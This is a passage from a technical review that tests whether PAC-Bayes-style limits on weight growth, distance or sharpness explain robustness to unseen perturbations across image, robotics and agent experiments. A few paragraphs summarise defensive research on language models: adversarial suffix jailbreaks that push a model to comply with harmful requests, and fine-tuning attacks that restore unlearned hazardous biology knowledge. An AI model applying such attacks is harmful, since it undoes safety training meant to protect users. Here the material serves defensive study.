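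The rule (0.5, 0.5) has the smallest norm of all rules that score at least 1, and it still classifies correctly after a shift of 1.5 in either coordinate. In this example, limiting the norm protects against shifts that were absent from training, through the geometric mechanism.

The protection comes from the small norm, rather than from staying close to the prior or having a short description. Suppose training starts at (101, −100) and the analyst centres the prior there. The rule already fits the data, so training need not move it, and the distance term is zero. The rule also has a short description, but a shift of just over 0.01 in the first coordinate makes it fail.

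Now suppose the training set also contains inputs whose first coordinate has shifted by 3 against the label, which turns (y, y) into (−2y, y). The rule (0.5, 0.5) misclassifies them. To score at least 1 on both kinds of input, the weights must satisfy w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 and −2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1, and the smallest-norm solution is (0, 1). This rule is unaffected by shifts in the first coordinate but fails when the second shifts by 1.5, a shift that the original rule (0.5, 0.5) classifies correctly. If the first coordinate shifts by only 0.5 in training, the smallest-norm solution is (0.4, 0.8), and the tolerance for shifts in the second coordinate falls less, from 2 to 1.5.

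No other penalty on the weights would solve the problem, because a penalty only affects which of the model's possible rules is learned, and every one of them fails on the following example. An input with label −1 becomes (2, −1) when its first coordinate shifts by 3, and an input with label 1 becomes (1, −0.5) when its second shifts by 1.5. These two points lie in the same direction from the origin, so every linear rule through the origin gives them the same label and misclassifies one of them.

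### A bound that contains the new corruptions

Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, try to make image classifiers robust to corruptions absent from training. Their method, AdA, uses a second network that normally reconstructs or sharpens pictures but distorts them when its weights are changed slightly. For each training picture, AdA searches for the weight change that most raises the classifier's loss. In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, this change is at most 1.5% of each layer's weights. The classifier then trains on the distorted picture, so a perturbation of the second network's weights becomes a perturbation of the classifier's input.

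Let α be the unknown distribution of corruptions at test time and θ the classifier's weights. The PAC-Bayes bound of Calian and colleagues holds with probability at least 1 − η for n training pictures:

risk under α ≤ training error under α + 4√((KL + ln(2n/η))/n).

Both errors are averages over random noise in the classifier's weights. If the prior is centred at zero and has the same width σ as the noise, the KL divergence is ‖θ‖²/(2σ²). The last term then vanishes as the data grow, provided that θ "does not grow fast" or, more exactly, that ‖θ‖² grows more slowly than the number of pictures.

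The growth condition controls only the last term. The first term is the error on training images under corruptions not seen in training, and Calian and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can minimise it directly without samples from α.

An assumption called corruption coverage bridges this gap. It requires a known distribution β that gives positive probability to every set of corruptions with positive probability under α. The corruptions in β must also leave the correct label unchanged. DeepAugment, an earlier method that distorts images by passing them through networks with hand-designed changes, trains on random samples from such a β. AdA instead searches for the worst corruption that β allows.

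The difference matters if β and α give a corruption very different probabilities. Suppose fog makes up 1% of β and 50% of α. A classifier that fails on all foggy pictures and no others has an average error of 1% under β and 50% under α. But if only 1% of pictures have *any* corruption in β that fools the classifier, its error under α is at most 1%. Generalisation to unseen corruptions therefore depends on whether β includes the corruptions in α and on the search for the worst case, not on the norm of the weights.

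In practice, the covered set doesn't include every future corruption. In an appendix, Calian and colleagues account for this by allowing a share of future corruptions to fall outside the set, and they also allow a share of pictures to lie too close to the boundary between classes. With unlimited data, their upper bound on the error is the sum of these two shares. If 10% of future corruptions are uncovered and 2% of pictures are too close to the boundary, the error can still be as high as 12%.

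The AdA paper tested whether the second network could reproduce the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 corruptions, each at five strengths. For each corrupted picture, the network's weights were adjusted until it turned the clean picture into the corrupted one as closely as possible. A super-resolution network called EDSR reached an average structural similarity of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match, though it matched snow and brightness less closely. However, this fitting used only a light penalty on large weight changes, not the 1.5% limit from training, so it does not show that AdA's search could have found these corruptions.

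AdA with EDSR lowered the average error on CIFAR-10-C from 29.4% to 15.5%. Adding it to DeepAugment and AugMix, which mixes simple image operations, lowered the error only from 8.0% to 7.8%. On ImageNet, the best combination that included AdA had a corruption error of 62.9, measured relative to an older network, compared with 70.1 for DeepAugment and AugMix without AdA.

Calian and colleagues also added random noise to the weights of a trained classifier, as the bound requires. Noise at 2% of the largest weight in each block left the corruption error at 8.8%, and noise at 10% raised it to 31.3%. They regard this as support for the PAC-Bayes analysis. It shows that the first term can stay low under a little noise, but the second, the complexity term, is then very large. The classifier has about 23 million weights, so even if a typical weight is only a tenth of the largest in its block, 2%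 noise gives a complexity term of about 300.

### Staying close to a pretrained model

Chopra and colleagues make the most explicit claim that closeness to the starting weights protects against several kinds of shift at once. They limit the largest of the three risks (on ordinary, shifted and attacked images) by

R̂ + ‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2nσ²) + ln(2n/δ)/(2n) + (σ²/2)·T + D + λ*.

R̂ is the training error on ordinary images, θ₀ is the pretrained weights, and T is the expected sum of the curvatures of the largest risk. D measures how far apart the distributions are by comparing how often pairs of models from the class disagree on each. λ* is the error of the best single model across the distributions.

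Staying closer to the pretrained network θ₀ during training reduces the second term, but D and λ* don't depend on which model training selects. Restricting the class to networks close to θ₀ could shrink D, since such networks rarely disagree. If the class contains only θ₀, D is zero, but λ* then includes that network's error on the shifted data, which the bound was meant to limit.

This extreme case indicates that staying close to the pretrained network can preserve the abilities it already has. For example, WiSE-FT's zero-shot accuracy was only about one point above the 59.3% that Chopra and colleagues measured for CLIP before fine-tuning, and both models scored 0% under attack.

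The statistical part of the printed theorem also needs care, because its allowance for sampling error has no square root and can be too small. For a model fixed in advance that errs on half of all examples, with a sample of 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the allowance is about 0.015 percentage points, but the measured error rate typically differs from the true one by about 0.22 points. The inequality would then fail for nearly half of all samples, unless T, D or λ* made up the difference.

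D is impossible to compute for large networks, so Chopra and colleagues instead compare the means and covariances of the network's internal features on each distribution. Two distributions can match in both and still differ. For example, a variable that is 1 or −1 with equal probability has the same mean and variance as a standard normal variable, but it never falls within half a unit of zero, while the normal variable does 38% of the time. Without a further assumption about the features, matching these statistics does not guarantee that D is small.

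The GRACE method combines low-rank adapters, training against attacks on both the pictures and the weights, and a feature penalty. The penalty is the volume spanned by the feature vectors of the clean picture, the attacked picture, and the clean picture under perturbed weights. This volume is zero whenever the three vectors lie in one plane, even if they point in quite different directions.

The table shows accuracy in per cent after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The shifted sets are a new ImageNet test set, sketches, and artistic renditions. The hard natural photographs come from two collections that ordinary classifiers tend to misclassify.

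| | ImageNet | ImageNet under attack | Shifted sets | Hard natural photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained CLIP | 63.4 | 0.0 | 55.6 | 35.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.9 | 0.0 | 56.0 | 25.8 |
| GRACE | 74.2 | 25.4 | 54.4 | 22.7 |

GRACE gains most under attack, but its training included attacks of the same kind and size. The test used a stronger method to find attacks but kept them within the same limit, so this gain is not evidence about unseen perturbations. On the shifted sets and the hard photographs, which were not used in fine-tuning, GRACE did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning and worse than the pretrained model.

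Chopra and colleagues report a correlation of −0.82 between the distance the weights moved and zero-shot performance, but individual methods follow this trend less closely. PMG-AFT, which trains on attacks but stays near the pretrained model, moved the weights by 13% and kept a zero-shot accuracy of 45.2%, while ordinary fine-tuning moved them by 38% and kept 57.2%. All the methods whose zero-shot accuracy fell below 50% had trained on attacks, so part of the apparent effect of distance may come from attack training.

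### Flat minima and the disappearing norm

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, limits the curvature of the loss instead of the distance. At each step it finds a small weight perturbation that raises the loss on the current batch, computes the gradient at the perturbed weights, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This steers training away from regions where a small change in the weights greatly increases the loss.

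SAM's theoretical justification starts from a PAC-Bayes bound that contains the average training loss under Gaussian weight noise. Since most noise vectors are shorter than some radius ρ, this average is at most roughly the worst loss within ρ, and Foret and colleagues replace the average with that worst loss. They also assume that weight noise does not lower the risk, so the bound applies to the unperturbed network. The substitution only loosens the bound and does not justify preferring the worst case to the average. Jacobson and colleagues also consider a meaningful bound for SAM's measure of sharpness hard to obtain.

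Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Wu, Xia and Wang introduced in 2020, combines this idea with attacks on the input. It first attacks the training images, then perturbs the weights to raise the loss on the attacked images. The size of each layer's perturbation is a fixed fraction of the norm of that layer's weights.

The PAC-Bayes argument for AWP sets the noise scale in proportion to the weight norm, σ = c‖w‖. The KL divergence ‖w‖²/(2σ²) then equals 1/(2c²), which does not depend on the weights. Training can therefore reduce only the sharpness term, which is why the argument supports seeking flat minima.

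The bound still depends on the number of weights. In a network with 11 million weights, noise with a tenth of the weight vector's norm gives a KL divergence of 550 million nats, whatever that norm is, so the bound is vacuous for any ordinary training set.

The bound may also be invalid, because the width of the prior now depends on the trained weights. Calian and colleagues raise this problem for noise proportional to each individual weight, and instead take their noise widths from a network trained on a different but similar dataset. That makes the prior valid, but with the widths fixed in advance, the norm of the new network matters again. For a single overall width, a union bound over candidate values is enough, as in Dziugaite and Roy's calculation. When the noise does scale with the norm, weight decay no longer lowers the complexity term, which removes step 3 of the argument about model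 growth.

The same cancellation occurs in Jacobson and colleagues' work. Their complexity term rises with the weight norm only if σ is fixed. In their experiments, the noise is proportional to the largest weight in each filter, because analog chips map the weights onto a fixed physical range. Shrinking all the weights together therefore shrinks the noise too, so the experiments do not test whether a smaller norm helps. The bound is also vacuous, since for a network with 11 million weights and 50,000 pictures, noise as wide as a typical weight gives a complexity term of about 6.

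The part of their theorem that goes beyond the training noise applies the quadratic approximation for sharpness, ½σ²T, to the expected loss, and doesn't use PAC-Bayes. If T is positive, weaker noise raises the expected loss less than stronger noise does, so a bound for the stronger noise also holds for the weaker noise, as long as both are small enough for the approximation.

The formula depends only on the variance of the noise, so it also predicts that the shape of the noise matters little. Jacobson and colleagues tested this with Laplace noise, which produces more extreme values than Gaussian noise. At the highest strength, the best network trained with Gaussian weight noise had 68.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100, the best trained with Laplace noise had 68.3%, and a network trained without noise had 54.1%.

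This is real transfer to another type of noise, but both types are independent weight noise with mean zero. The analogous argument for small pixel noise would cover a change from Gaussian to Laplace noise, but not blur, which shifts each picture in a direction that depends on its content. The first-order effect of the noise averages out to zero over many draws, whereas that of blur need not.

### From stable weights to stable inputs

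SAM and AWP perturb a classifier's weights, so protection against perturbed images requires a link between weight and input perturbations. A fully connected first layer provides this link. Let W be its weight matrix and x an input. An input perturbation δ changes the layer's output by Wδ. The weight perturbation U = Wδxᵀ/‖x‖² produces the same change, and its Frobenius norm is at most ‖W‖₂‖δ‖/‖x‖. With ‖W‖₂ = 2, ‖x‖ = 10 and ‖δ‖ = 0.1, this bound is 0.02. If no weight perturbation with norm up to 0.02 changes the network's answer on x, then no input perturbation of length 0.1 does either.

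However, the required U depends on the image, while SAM looks for one perturbation that raises the average loss over a batch. A perturbation that greatly raises the loss on a single image may barely affect that average. Convolutional layers weaken the link further because their shared filters rule out most of the required changes.

Calian and colleagues included both methods as baselines on CIFAR-10. Compared with ordinary training, SAM lowered the error by 5.0 percentage points on clean pictures and by an average of 4.8 on corrupted ones. It thus helped about as much with new corruptions as with new clean pictures, as one would expect if the gain came from better generalisation on the training distribution. But the error on noisy pictures rose from 43.0% to 49.4%. SAM raised accuracy from 17.4% to 48.1% against attacks that changed each pixel by at most one brightness step, but its accuracy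 was only 0.01% against attacks of Euclidean length 0.5.

AWP gives better evidence for the geometric mechanism. The table compares it with ordinary attack training, with both methods using attacks of length 0.5.

| | Ordinary training | Attack training | Attack training with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attacks of length 0.5 | 0.0% | 67.1% | 71.8% |
| Accuracy under attacks of length 1.0 | 0.0% | 30.7% | 44.8% |
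| Error on fog | 17.0% | 33.9% | 35.3% |
| Error on reduced contrast | 28.6% | 44.8% | 46.7% |

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) added 14 points against attacks twice as large as those in training. Its PAC-Bayes bound does not predict this gain, since it covers only attacks of the training size, but a larger safe radius would explain it. On fog and contrast changes, the same network did slightly worse than one trained with plain adversarial training, and both did much worse than a network trained without attacks.

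A linear rule shows how lower sensitivity could come with this weakness. Reducing the contrast by 90% shrinks the differences between pictures to a tenth, and the part of the score that depends on those differences shrinks equally. Any fixed offset in the score stays the same, so it may then decide the answer. Small weights don't protect against this, because they shrink the useful signal as well.

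### A weight penalty and a sensitivity limit in one system

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Information Bottleneck for Uncertainty-Aware DRAM Equalization* (Usama and Chang, 2026) uses both mechanisms, in separate components. Signals are distorted on the way from a computer's processor to its memory chips, and an equaliser is a filter that corrects them. Usama and Chang trained a policy to choose the equaliser's four or eight settings. They measured success by how much the settings enlarged the "eye opening", the clear region in voltage and time that separates one symbol from another.

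For the statistical part, they state the standard PAC-Bayes theorem and add λ‖θ‖²/(2σ_P²) to the training loss, with λ = 0.001 and prior variance σ_P² = 1. They describe this as "ensuring that learned policies generalize beyond the training distribution". The theorem does not ensure this, because it only bounds risk on the distribution that the training data came from.

The evidence comes from eight memory units, six for training and two for testing. With the penalty, eye opening improved by 38.9% on the test units, 1.9 percentage points less than on the training units. Without it, eye opening improved by 35.7% on the test units, 7.5 points less than in training. The result is useful for new units of the same kind. Whether testing on new units counts as a shift depends on how much the units differ, which is hard to judge from two test units.

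A penalty on ‖θ‖² is ordinary weight decay, so it is puzzling that Usama and Chang list a separate L2 penalty, also with λ = 0.001, that reached only 37.2% with a gap of 4.3 points. Their formula cannot explain the difference, which could come from the strength of the penalty, random variation, or something in the implementation that the formula omits.

Their numerical bound is doubtful too. They report a training risk of 0.265, a true risk of 0.271 and a bound of 0.276 with 1.8 million waveforms. The KL divergence they give elsewhere, 2.34 nats, would put the bound at 0.267, below the measured true risk. A bound of 0.276 corresponds to a divergence of roughly 400 nats. The waveforms also overlap, since each contains 10,000 points and starts one point after the previous one. If the 300,000 waveforms from each unit form one continuous recording, they contain only about 31 separate stretches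 of signal, or about 186 across the six units. With 186 independent examples and a divergence of 400 nats, the bound would be vacuous.

For the geometric part, Usama and Chang limit sensitivity by giving every layer a spectral norm of 1. Under Gaussian input noise of strength 0.05, which their training algorithm doesn't add, eye opening improved by 38.6% with this normalisation and 29.8% without it. On clean signals, the normalised version was 0.6 points worse. The test varied the normalisation but not the weight penalty, so the resistance to noise isn't evidence for the PAC-Bayes term.

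The formal guarantee covers only a small part of this gain. The certified radius is 0.0048, while noise of strength 0.05 on 10,000 points moves a signal a distance of about 5, roughly a thousand times further if both figures use the same scale. The certificate also relies on an estimate of how fast the eye opening changes, taken from randomly chosen pairs of test samples. Random pairs can miss the steepest change, and the eye-opening measure jumps at some boundaries.

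### Learned invariance as a rival explanation

Training on perturbed examples can also teach a model to ignore what the perturbation changes. In the linear example, training with shifts of 3 in the first coordinate produced the rule (0, 1), which gives that coordinate no weight. Shifts of any size in that coordinate therefore leave the rule's output unchanged, although its safe radius is only 1. Smaller growth cannot explain this, because the rule's norm is larger than that of (0.5, 0.5).

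*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (Lyle et al., 2020) compares data augmentation, which trains on transformed copies of each example, with feature averaging, which averages a network's features over all the transformations. The paper proves PAC-Bayes results for both and shows that averaging gives the tighter bound. One reason is that averaging can make different networks compute the same function, and treating those networks as one, as with rescaled networks, never increases the KL divergence.

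Averaging a model's outputs over the four right-angle rotations of a picture gives the same result for all four, for any weights and any picture. Augmentation only encourages this invariance on the training data. Lyle and colleagues found that an invariance learned through augmentation can fail outside the training distribution.

For example, a small ReLU network might compute the score x₂ + max(x₁ − 10, 0). The first coordinate doesn't affect the score while it is below 10, as it is for every training input in the linear example. Shifting the first coordinate of an input with label −1 by 20, from −1 to 19, changes the score to −1 + 9 = 8, so the network misclassifies the input.

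Limiting model growth could help in this case, because weight decay would tend to remove a unit that contributes nothing on the training data. The smaller network would then ignore the first coordinate everywhere. But this depends on training with the perturbed examples, which are the evidence that the first coordinate is unreliable. Without them, the smallest-norm rule was (0.5, 0.5), which fails at a shift of 3.

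Exact averaging is not available for most image corruptions. Rotating an image by right angles only ever produces the same four images, but blurring an already blurred image can produce one blurrier than any in the original set. A network therefore has to learn invariance to blur, fog and noise from training examples, and how far that invariance extends depends on which examples are used.

If small norms provide the protection, networks with equal norms and margins should have similar guarantees against new perturbations, whatever they trained on. If learned invariance provides it, the choice of training perturbations should matter most. One of AdA's ablations favours invariance. Calian and colleagues trained classifiers with the same weight decay and varied only how hard AdA searched for harmful corruptions. The error on CIFAR-10-C was 29.4% with ordinary training, 28.4% with random distortions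 and no search, and 15.5% with ten search steps. They do not report the final weight norms, so the search may also have changed the norms.

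## What happens in experiments with unseen perturbations?

If a model's protection comes mainly from learned invariances, it should extend to perturbations that resemble those in training and weaken for others. Experiments on image classifiers have shown roughly this pattern since 2018.

### How far robustness carries over

Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks on distorted pictures. The networks did better than people on the distortions they were trained on but very badly on others. For example, training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did not make networks robust to uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, or vice versa.

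In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) found similar limits for attacks. They tried 32 attacks of five types on networks trained to resist attacks. Resistance to one type did not always carry over to another, and training on one type sometimes made a network more vulnerable to another. The outcome depended on the size of the perturbation, so testing at a single size can be misleading.

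In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) used a network's internal features to measure how similar the training distortions were to the test corruptions. Errors were lower when the two were more similar. Some leading training methods did noticeably worse on new corruptions chosen to differ from those in the standard benchmark. A good score on a benchmark such as CIFAR-10-C may therefore be partly due to its corruptions resembling the training distortions.

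Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) derived a bound for new attacks in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. It depends on variation, which is how far apart an attack can push the network's features for two perturbed copies of the same input. Penalising variation under the training attack improved accuracy under unforeseen attacks. The penalty can help only if features that barely move under the training attack also barely move under the new one. Like the bound of Herceg and Antunes, their bound concerns the model's sensitivity and contains no measure of growth.

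Robots face a wider range of perturbations than image classifiers. A vision-language-action model takes camera pictures and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested several of these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Their 17 perturbations affected the camera pictures, the instructions, the surroundings or the robot's actions.

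BYOVLA, one of the methods tested, uses other large models to find irrelevant parts of the camera image and paint over them. It raised the success rate by 22.3 percentage points with dead pixels and by 7.3 points under Gaussian noise, but by only 4.0 points on average across all visual corruptions. If that average covers the six camera perturbations, the success rate fell slightly on average across the other four. BYOVLA brought no gain on non-visual perturbations, which is unsurprising because it only edits images, but it shows that visual robustness implies little about the robustness of the robot as a whole.

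Guo and colleagues then trained the model π₀ against worst-case action noise and the input perturbations found to be most harmful as training went on. This raised its average success rate over the 17 perturbations by 12.6 points. Because training included perturbations, the gain is not clear evidence of resistance to unseen ones. The choice of starting model mattered more, as π₀ outperformed the older model OpenVLA by 27.9 points.

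Such figures are difficult to compare between papers. When Guo and colleagues tested π₀ on LIBERO, it failed completely at an action noise level of 0.1. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *RobustVLA*, ran π₀ on LIBERO under Gaussian action noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and it succeeded in 77.5% of attempts. This gap is far larger than most of the gains that either group reports, and may come from differences in how they defined and applied the noise.

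The best evidence for transfer to stronger perturbations comes from language models. Some attacks add a string of text, called a suffix, to a harmful request to make the model comply. A longer suffix gives the attacker more freedom but takes more computation to find. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained five models to refuse harmful requests with suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens. Training with 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of attacks with suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every setting they tested.

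The theory concerns a much simpler model, a linear transformer that learns regression tasks from examples in its prompt. The part of the error bound that depends on suffix length grows with M_test²/M_train⁴, where M_train and M_test are the suffix lengths in training and at test time. If the test suffix becomes four times longer, doubling the training suffix keeps this part unchanged. In the language models, the attack success rate also rose with √M_test/M_train, with correlations above 0.7 when training and testing used the same method to find suffixes. When testing used a different method, the correlation was significant for only some of the models.

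Training with suffixes protected unevenly against attacks that don't use a suffix. On the language model Vicuna-7B, training with 20-token suffixes cut the success rate of one such attack from 76% to 0%. For another, in which a second language model writes the prompts, the rate fell from 84% to 42% after training with 20-token suffixes, but only to 55% with 50-token suffixes. Training with longer suffixes therefore did not always give better protection against other kinds of attack. The models also became somewhat worse at answering ordinary requests.

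This is not a PAC-Bayes result, since the bound of Fu and colleagues contains no KL divergence from a prior. Their experiments also varied the attacks but not a limit on growth. A simple explanation for the transfer is that the harmful request stays the same however long the suffix is, so a model that learns to respond to the request and ignore the suffix will also resist longer suffixes.

### Weight norm and policy drift

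To isolate the effect of growth, one could train copies of one model on the same data and perturbations, varying only a penalty on norm or distance, and then measure how much each copy grew and how accurate it was on ordinary data and on perturbations left out of training. Accuracy on ordinary data matters because a penalty that raises every score equally has improved generalisation to new examples but has not specifically helped with new perturbations. Neither Usama and Chang nor Chopra and colleagues isolated growth in this way.

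Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, start from a PAC-Bayes bound for networks trained on attacks. Let W_k be the weight matrix of layer k, T_k the sum of the loss curvatures for that layer, and σ_k² the variance of the weight noise in both prior and posterior. Each layer then adds

‖W_k‖_F²/(2λσ_k²) + T_k·σ_k²

to the bound, where λ is a positive parameter that sets how heavily the KL divergence counts. The sum is smallest when σ_k² = ‖W_k‖_F/√(2λT_k), and its value is then √(2/λ)·‖W_k‖_F·√T_k. The weight-curvature index adds up ‖W_k‖_F·√T_k over all layers.

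Multiplying a layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves this index unchanged, because each layer's curvature changes in a way that offsets the change in its weights. The index is 2 for both versions of the one-unit ReLU network in the earlier table, although their weight norms are very different. A smaller norm therefore lowers the index only if the loss does not become correspondingly sharper.

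The index is only part of the bound on the generalisation gap. The bound also contains the difference between the trained network's risk and the average risk of networks drawn from the posterior. Xu and Zhang leave this difference out, arguing that it shrinks along with the curvature part. This is a substantial assumption, because the difference concerns new data and is what derandomisation has to control.

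They report that the index correlates strongly with the generalisation gap under attack, and that adjusting the learning rate according to the index during training improves resistance to attacks. But the learning rate affects much besides norm and curvature, so the improvement does not isolate the effect of growth. They also cite studies in which flatness correlated poorly with the gap under attack, and sharper solutions sometimes had smaller gaps. The bound uses the same attack in training and testing, so even a perfect index would not show how well a model resists unseen attacks.

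Zhang and colleagues measure a different kind of growth, the drift in a robot's behaviour during reinforcement learning. Their bound limits how much less reward the trained robot collects than an expert would:

reward gap ≤ O(H·L_r·L_f^H) · (ε₀ + δ₁ + … + δ_N + λε_s + σ√d).

H is the number of steps in a task, and L_r and L_f limit how fast the reward and the next state can change. The model's initial difference from the expert is ε₀, and δᵢ is the largest change in its outputs at the i-th of N updates. The last two terms cover perturbations, where λ is the model's sensitivity to its observations, ε_s is the size of the observation perturbation, and σ is the strength of the noise in the robot's d action dimensions.

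This resembles the argument about model growth because accumulated change raises the bound. But it is not a PAC-Bayes bound, since it contains no training sample or confidence level, and δᵢ measures changes in outputs, not weights. The drift also adds the same amount to the bound regardless of the noise level, so limiting it gives no special protection against noise.

The sum of the δᵢ measures the length of the path, not the distance between its ends. A hundred updates of 0.01 add 1 to the sum even if the last policy is identical to the first. The distance between the starting and final policies would be enough to bound the final policy's drift, and by the triangle inequality it is never larger than the sum. The drift part of the bound is also smallest when no training takes place, so the bound cannot explain why training helps.

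Its numerical value is unlikely to be useful either. With L_f = 1.1 and 100 steps, the factor L_f^H is about 14,000. The proof also assumes that the reward changes gradually, but the robots in the experiments receive 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

Zhang and colleagues add two penalties to ordinary reinforcement learning. One limits how strongly the probability of an action responds to changes in the observation, and the other limits how far the average action moves from the previous model's average. Another variant adjusts the amount of training noise according to the robot's recent success. The table gives average success rates in per cent. OpenVLA-OFT learned only by imitation, and RIPT-VLA is a reinforcement-learning method without the penalties.

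| | Camera perturbations | Action noise | Rotated pictures with action noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80.6 | 53.5 | 69.5 |
| RIPT-VLA | 80.8 | 50.5 | 78.2 |
| With both penalties | 82.5 | 54.8 | 78.7 |
| With both penalties and adjusted noise | 82.2 | 54.7 | 82.1 |

The penalties alone improved on RIPT-VLA by 1.7, 4.3 and 0.5 points. In the last column, most of the improvement came with the adjusted training noise. Training includes observation and action noise, so it is unclear whether the perturbations in these tests count as unseen. Zhang and colleagues report that removing either penalty lowered success on rotated pictures with action noise. This is some evidence that limiting drift helps, but they did not measure how far the weights moved.

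In another experiment, training continued on new tasks with rotated images and action noise. RIPT-VLA's success rate fell during training, while the version with penalties gained 8 points on one task and 16 on another. The penalties evidently made learning more stable here. But the robot trained under the same perturbations used in the test, so the experiment measured adaptation to known conditions.

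### Flatness and sensitivity

Weight perturbations are central to research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained language model. An attacker can often restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the model on a few of the examples it was supposed to forget. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) treats this fine-tuning as a weight perturbation and uses sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to look for weights at which the knowledge stays hidden even after the small weight change that does most to restore it.

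The experiment tested a model with seven billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers, so higher figures mean better unlearning. Guessing among the four options would give 75% wrong answers. Ordinary ability is measured by accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test. NPO is the standard unlearning method to which the others were added.

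| | Ordinary ability | Before relearning | After 20 examples | After 60 examples | After three passes over 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44 | 74 | 57 | 37 | 37 |
| With SAM | 42 | 74 | 70 | 45 | 59 |
| With random weight noise | 41 | 74 | 65 | 41 | 42 |
| With weight averaging | 46 | 74 | 69 | 40 | 43 |

SAM gave the best protection but reduced ordinary ability by two points. Weight averaging, which combines the weights from several stages of training, protected almost as well against a short attack and did not reduce ordinary ability. Its advantage mostly disappeared when the attack used more examples or more passes. The paper's formula averages weights from the SAM version of training, so the result may not be due to averaging alone.

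The protection extended to some attacks unlike the one in the training objective. Fan and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on 60 examples of news, mathematics problems or film reviews, none of which came from the data to be forgotten. In all three cases, NPO with SAM kept more of its unlearning than plain NPO. However, a protected region with a radius of 0.001 gave little benefit, and one with a radius of 0.1 interfered with the unlearning.

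These results concern changes to the weights, but Fan and colleagues also tried adversarial prompts, which change only the input. Plain NPO lost much of its unlearning under these prompts, while the versions with SAM and with random weight noise lost none. So training the model to resist weight perturbations also protected it against an input perturbation, which is the step that the argument about model growth requires.

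They attribute SAM's greater resistance to a larger change from the original model's outputs at the start of an answer, though, rather than to restraint. They compared each unlearned model's output probabilities with those of the original model. Plain NPO had barely changed the probabilities of the first few tokens, which left it vulnerable to adversarial prompts, while SAM had changed them much more.

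RMU, an unlearning method that changes only three of the model's layers, kept 57% accuracy on MMLU, a test of general ability, but resisted relearning less well than NPO with SAM. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is because the attacker can change all the layers, including those that RMU left alone.

Fan and colleagues treat unlearning as a contest between the model's trainer and an attacker, and their analysis does not rely on PAC-Bayes. The PAC-Bayes bound behind SAM does not cover an attacker who changes the weights after training.

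A more direct way to protect against input perturbations is to limit the model's sensitivity to its inputs. Fang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models*, did this for agents that learn a world model, which predicts their surroundings, and then practise inside its predictions. The world model's Jacobian matrix describes how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. They added the Frobenius norm of this matrix, multiplied by 0.01, to the training loss.

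The experiments used two simulated walking robots, one with two legs and one with four, and averaged the rewards over five trials. None of the perturbations appeared in training. Normal gravity is 9.8 m/s².

| | Two legs, no penalty | Two legs, penalty | Four legs, no penalty | Four legs, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 967 | 967 | 968 | 972 |
| Strong noise on the whole picture | 333 | 619 | 194 | 242 |
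| Noise on 75% of the picture | 447 | 685 | 170 | 305 |
| Picture rotated by 30° | 198 | 226 | 389 | 611 |
| Gravity of 6 | 750 | 906 | 875 | 753 |
| Gravity of 2 | 381 | 679 | 329 | 401 |

This is good evidence that a penalty during training can help with unseen perturbations. The unperturbed rewards are almost equal, so the gains do not come from a better policy overall. The penalty helped in every test with altered pictures, though the two-legged robot still lost more than three quarters of its reward under a 30° rotation. It also helped in most tests with reduced gravity, but the four-legged robot did clearly worse with the penalty at a gravity of 6.

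The theory behind the penalty concerns errors that build up over time. If each predicted step multiplies an error by 1.1, the error is 117 times larger after 50 steps. Fang and colleagues use the Jacobian to bound this growth. Their theorem applies to small errors in the world model's internal state, so it does not guarantee good performance under a large rotation or a change in gravity.

None of this uses PAC-Bayes. The penalty limits sensitivity but not how far the weights move, and a model can have large weights and a small Jacobian if its layers partly cancel each other's effects. The experiment therefore supports the geometric mechanism but does not show whether smaller weight growth would have had the same effect.

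Fang and colleagues also varied the batch size, which affects the amount of random variation in each training step. A batch size of 32 gave higher rewards than 64 in five of six tests with rotated or partly masked pictures, and a nearly equal reward in the sixth. They attribute this to moderate noise in training, which they say has a regularising effect. But for this comparison they report rewards only on perturbed pictures, so the policy trained with batches of 32 may simply be better overall, with or without perturbations.

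### Growth in an agent's written skills

Some language-model agents improve by writing instructions for themselves, called skills, and revising them after each set of tasks. The model's weights stay fixed, so only the text grows. *SKILLEVOREG* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether limiting this growth helps the skills work in new situations.

They first let an existing method revise one set of spreadsheet instructions eight times without restraint. They then tested each version on 40 tasks with familiar workbook layouts and 40 similar tasks with more complicated layouts, such as several linked sheets. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

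| | Relative length | Validation tasks | Familiar layouts | New layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 28.3 | 50.8 | 12.5 |
| After round 1 | 4.8 | 65.8 | 63.3 | 35.8 |
| After round 4 | 13.9 | 54.2 | 54.2 | 46.7 |
| After round 8 | 23.6 | 59.2 | 61.7 | 37.5 |

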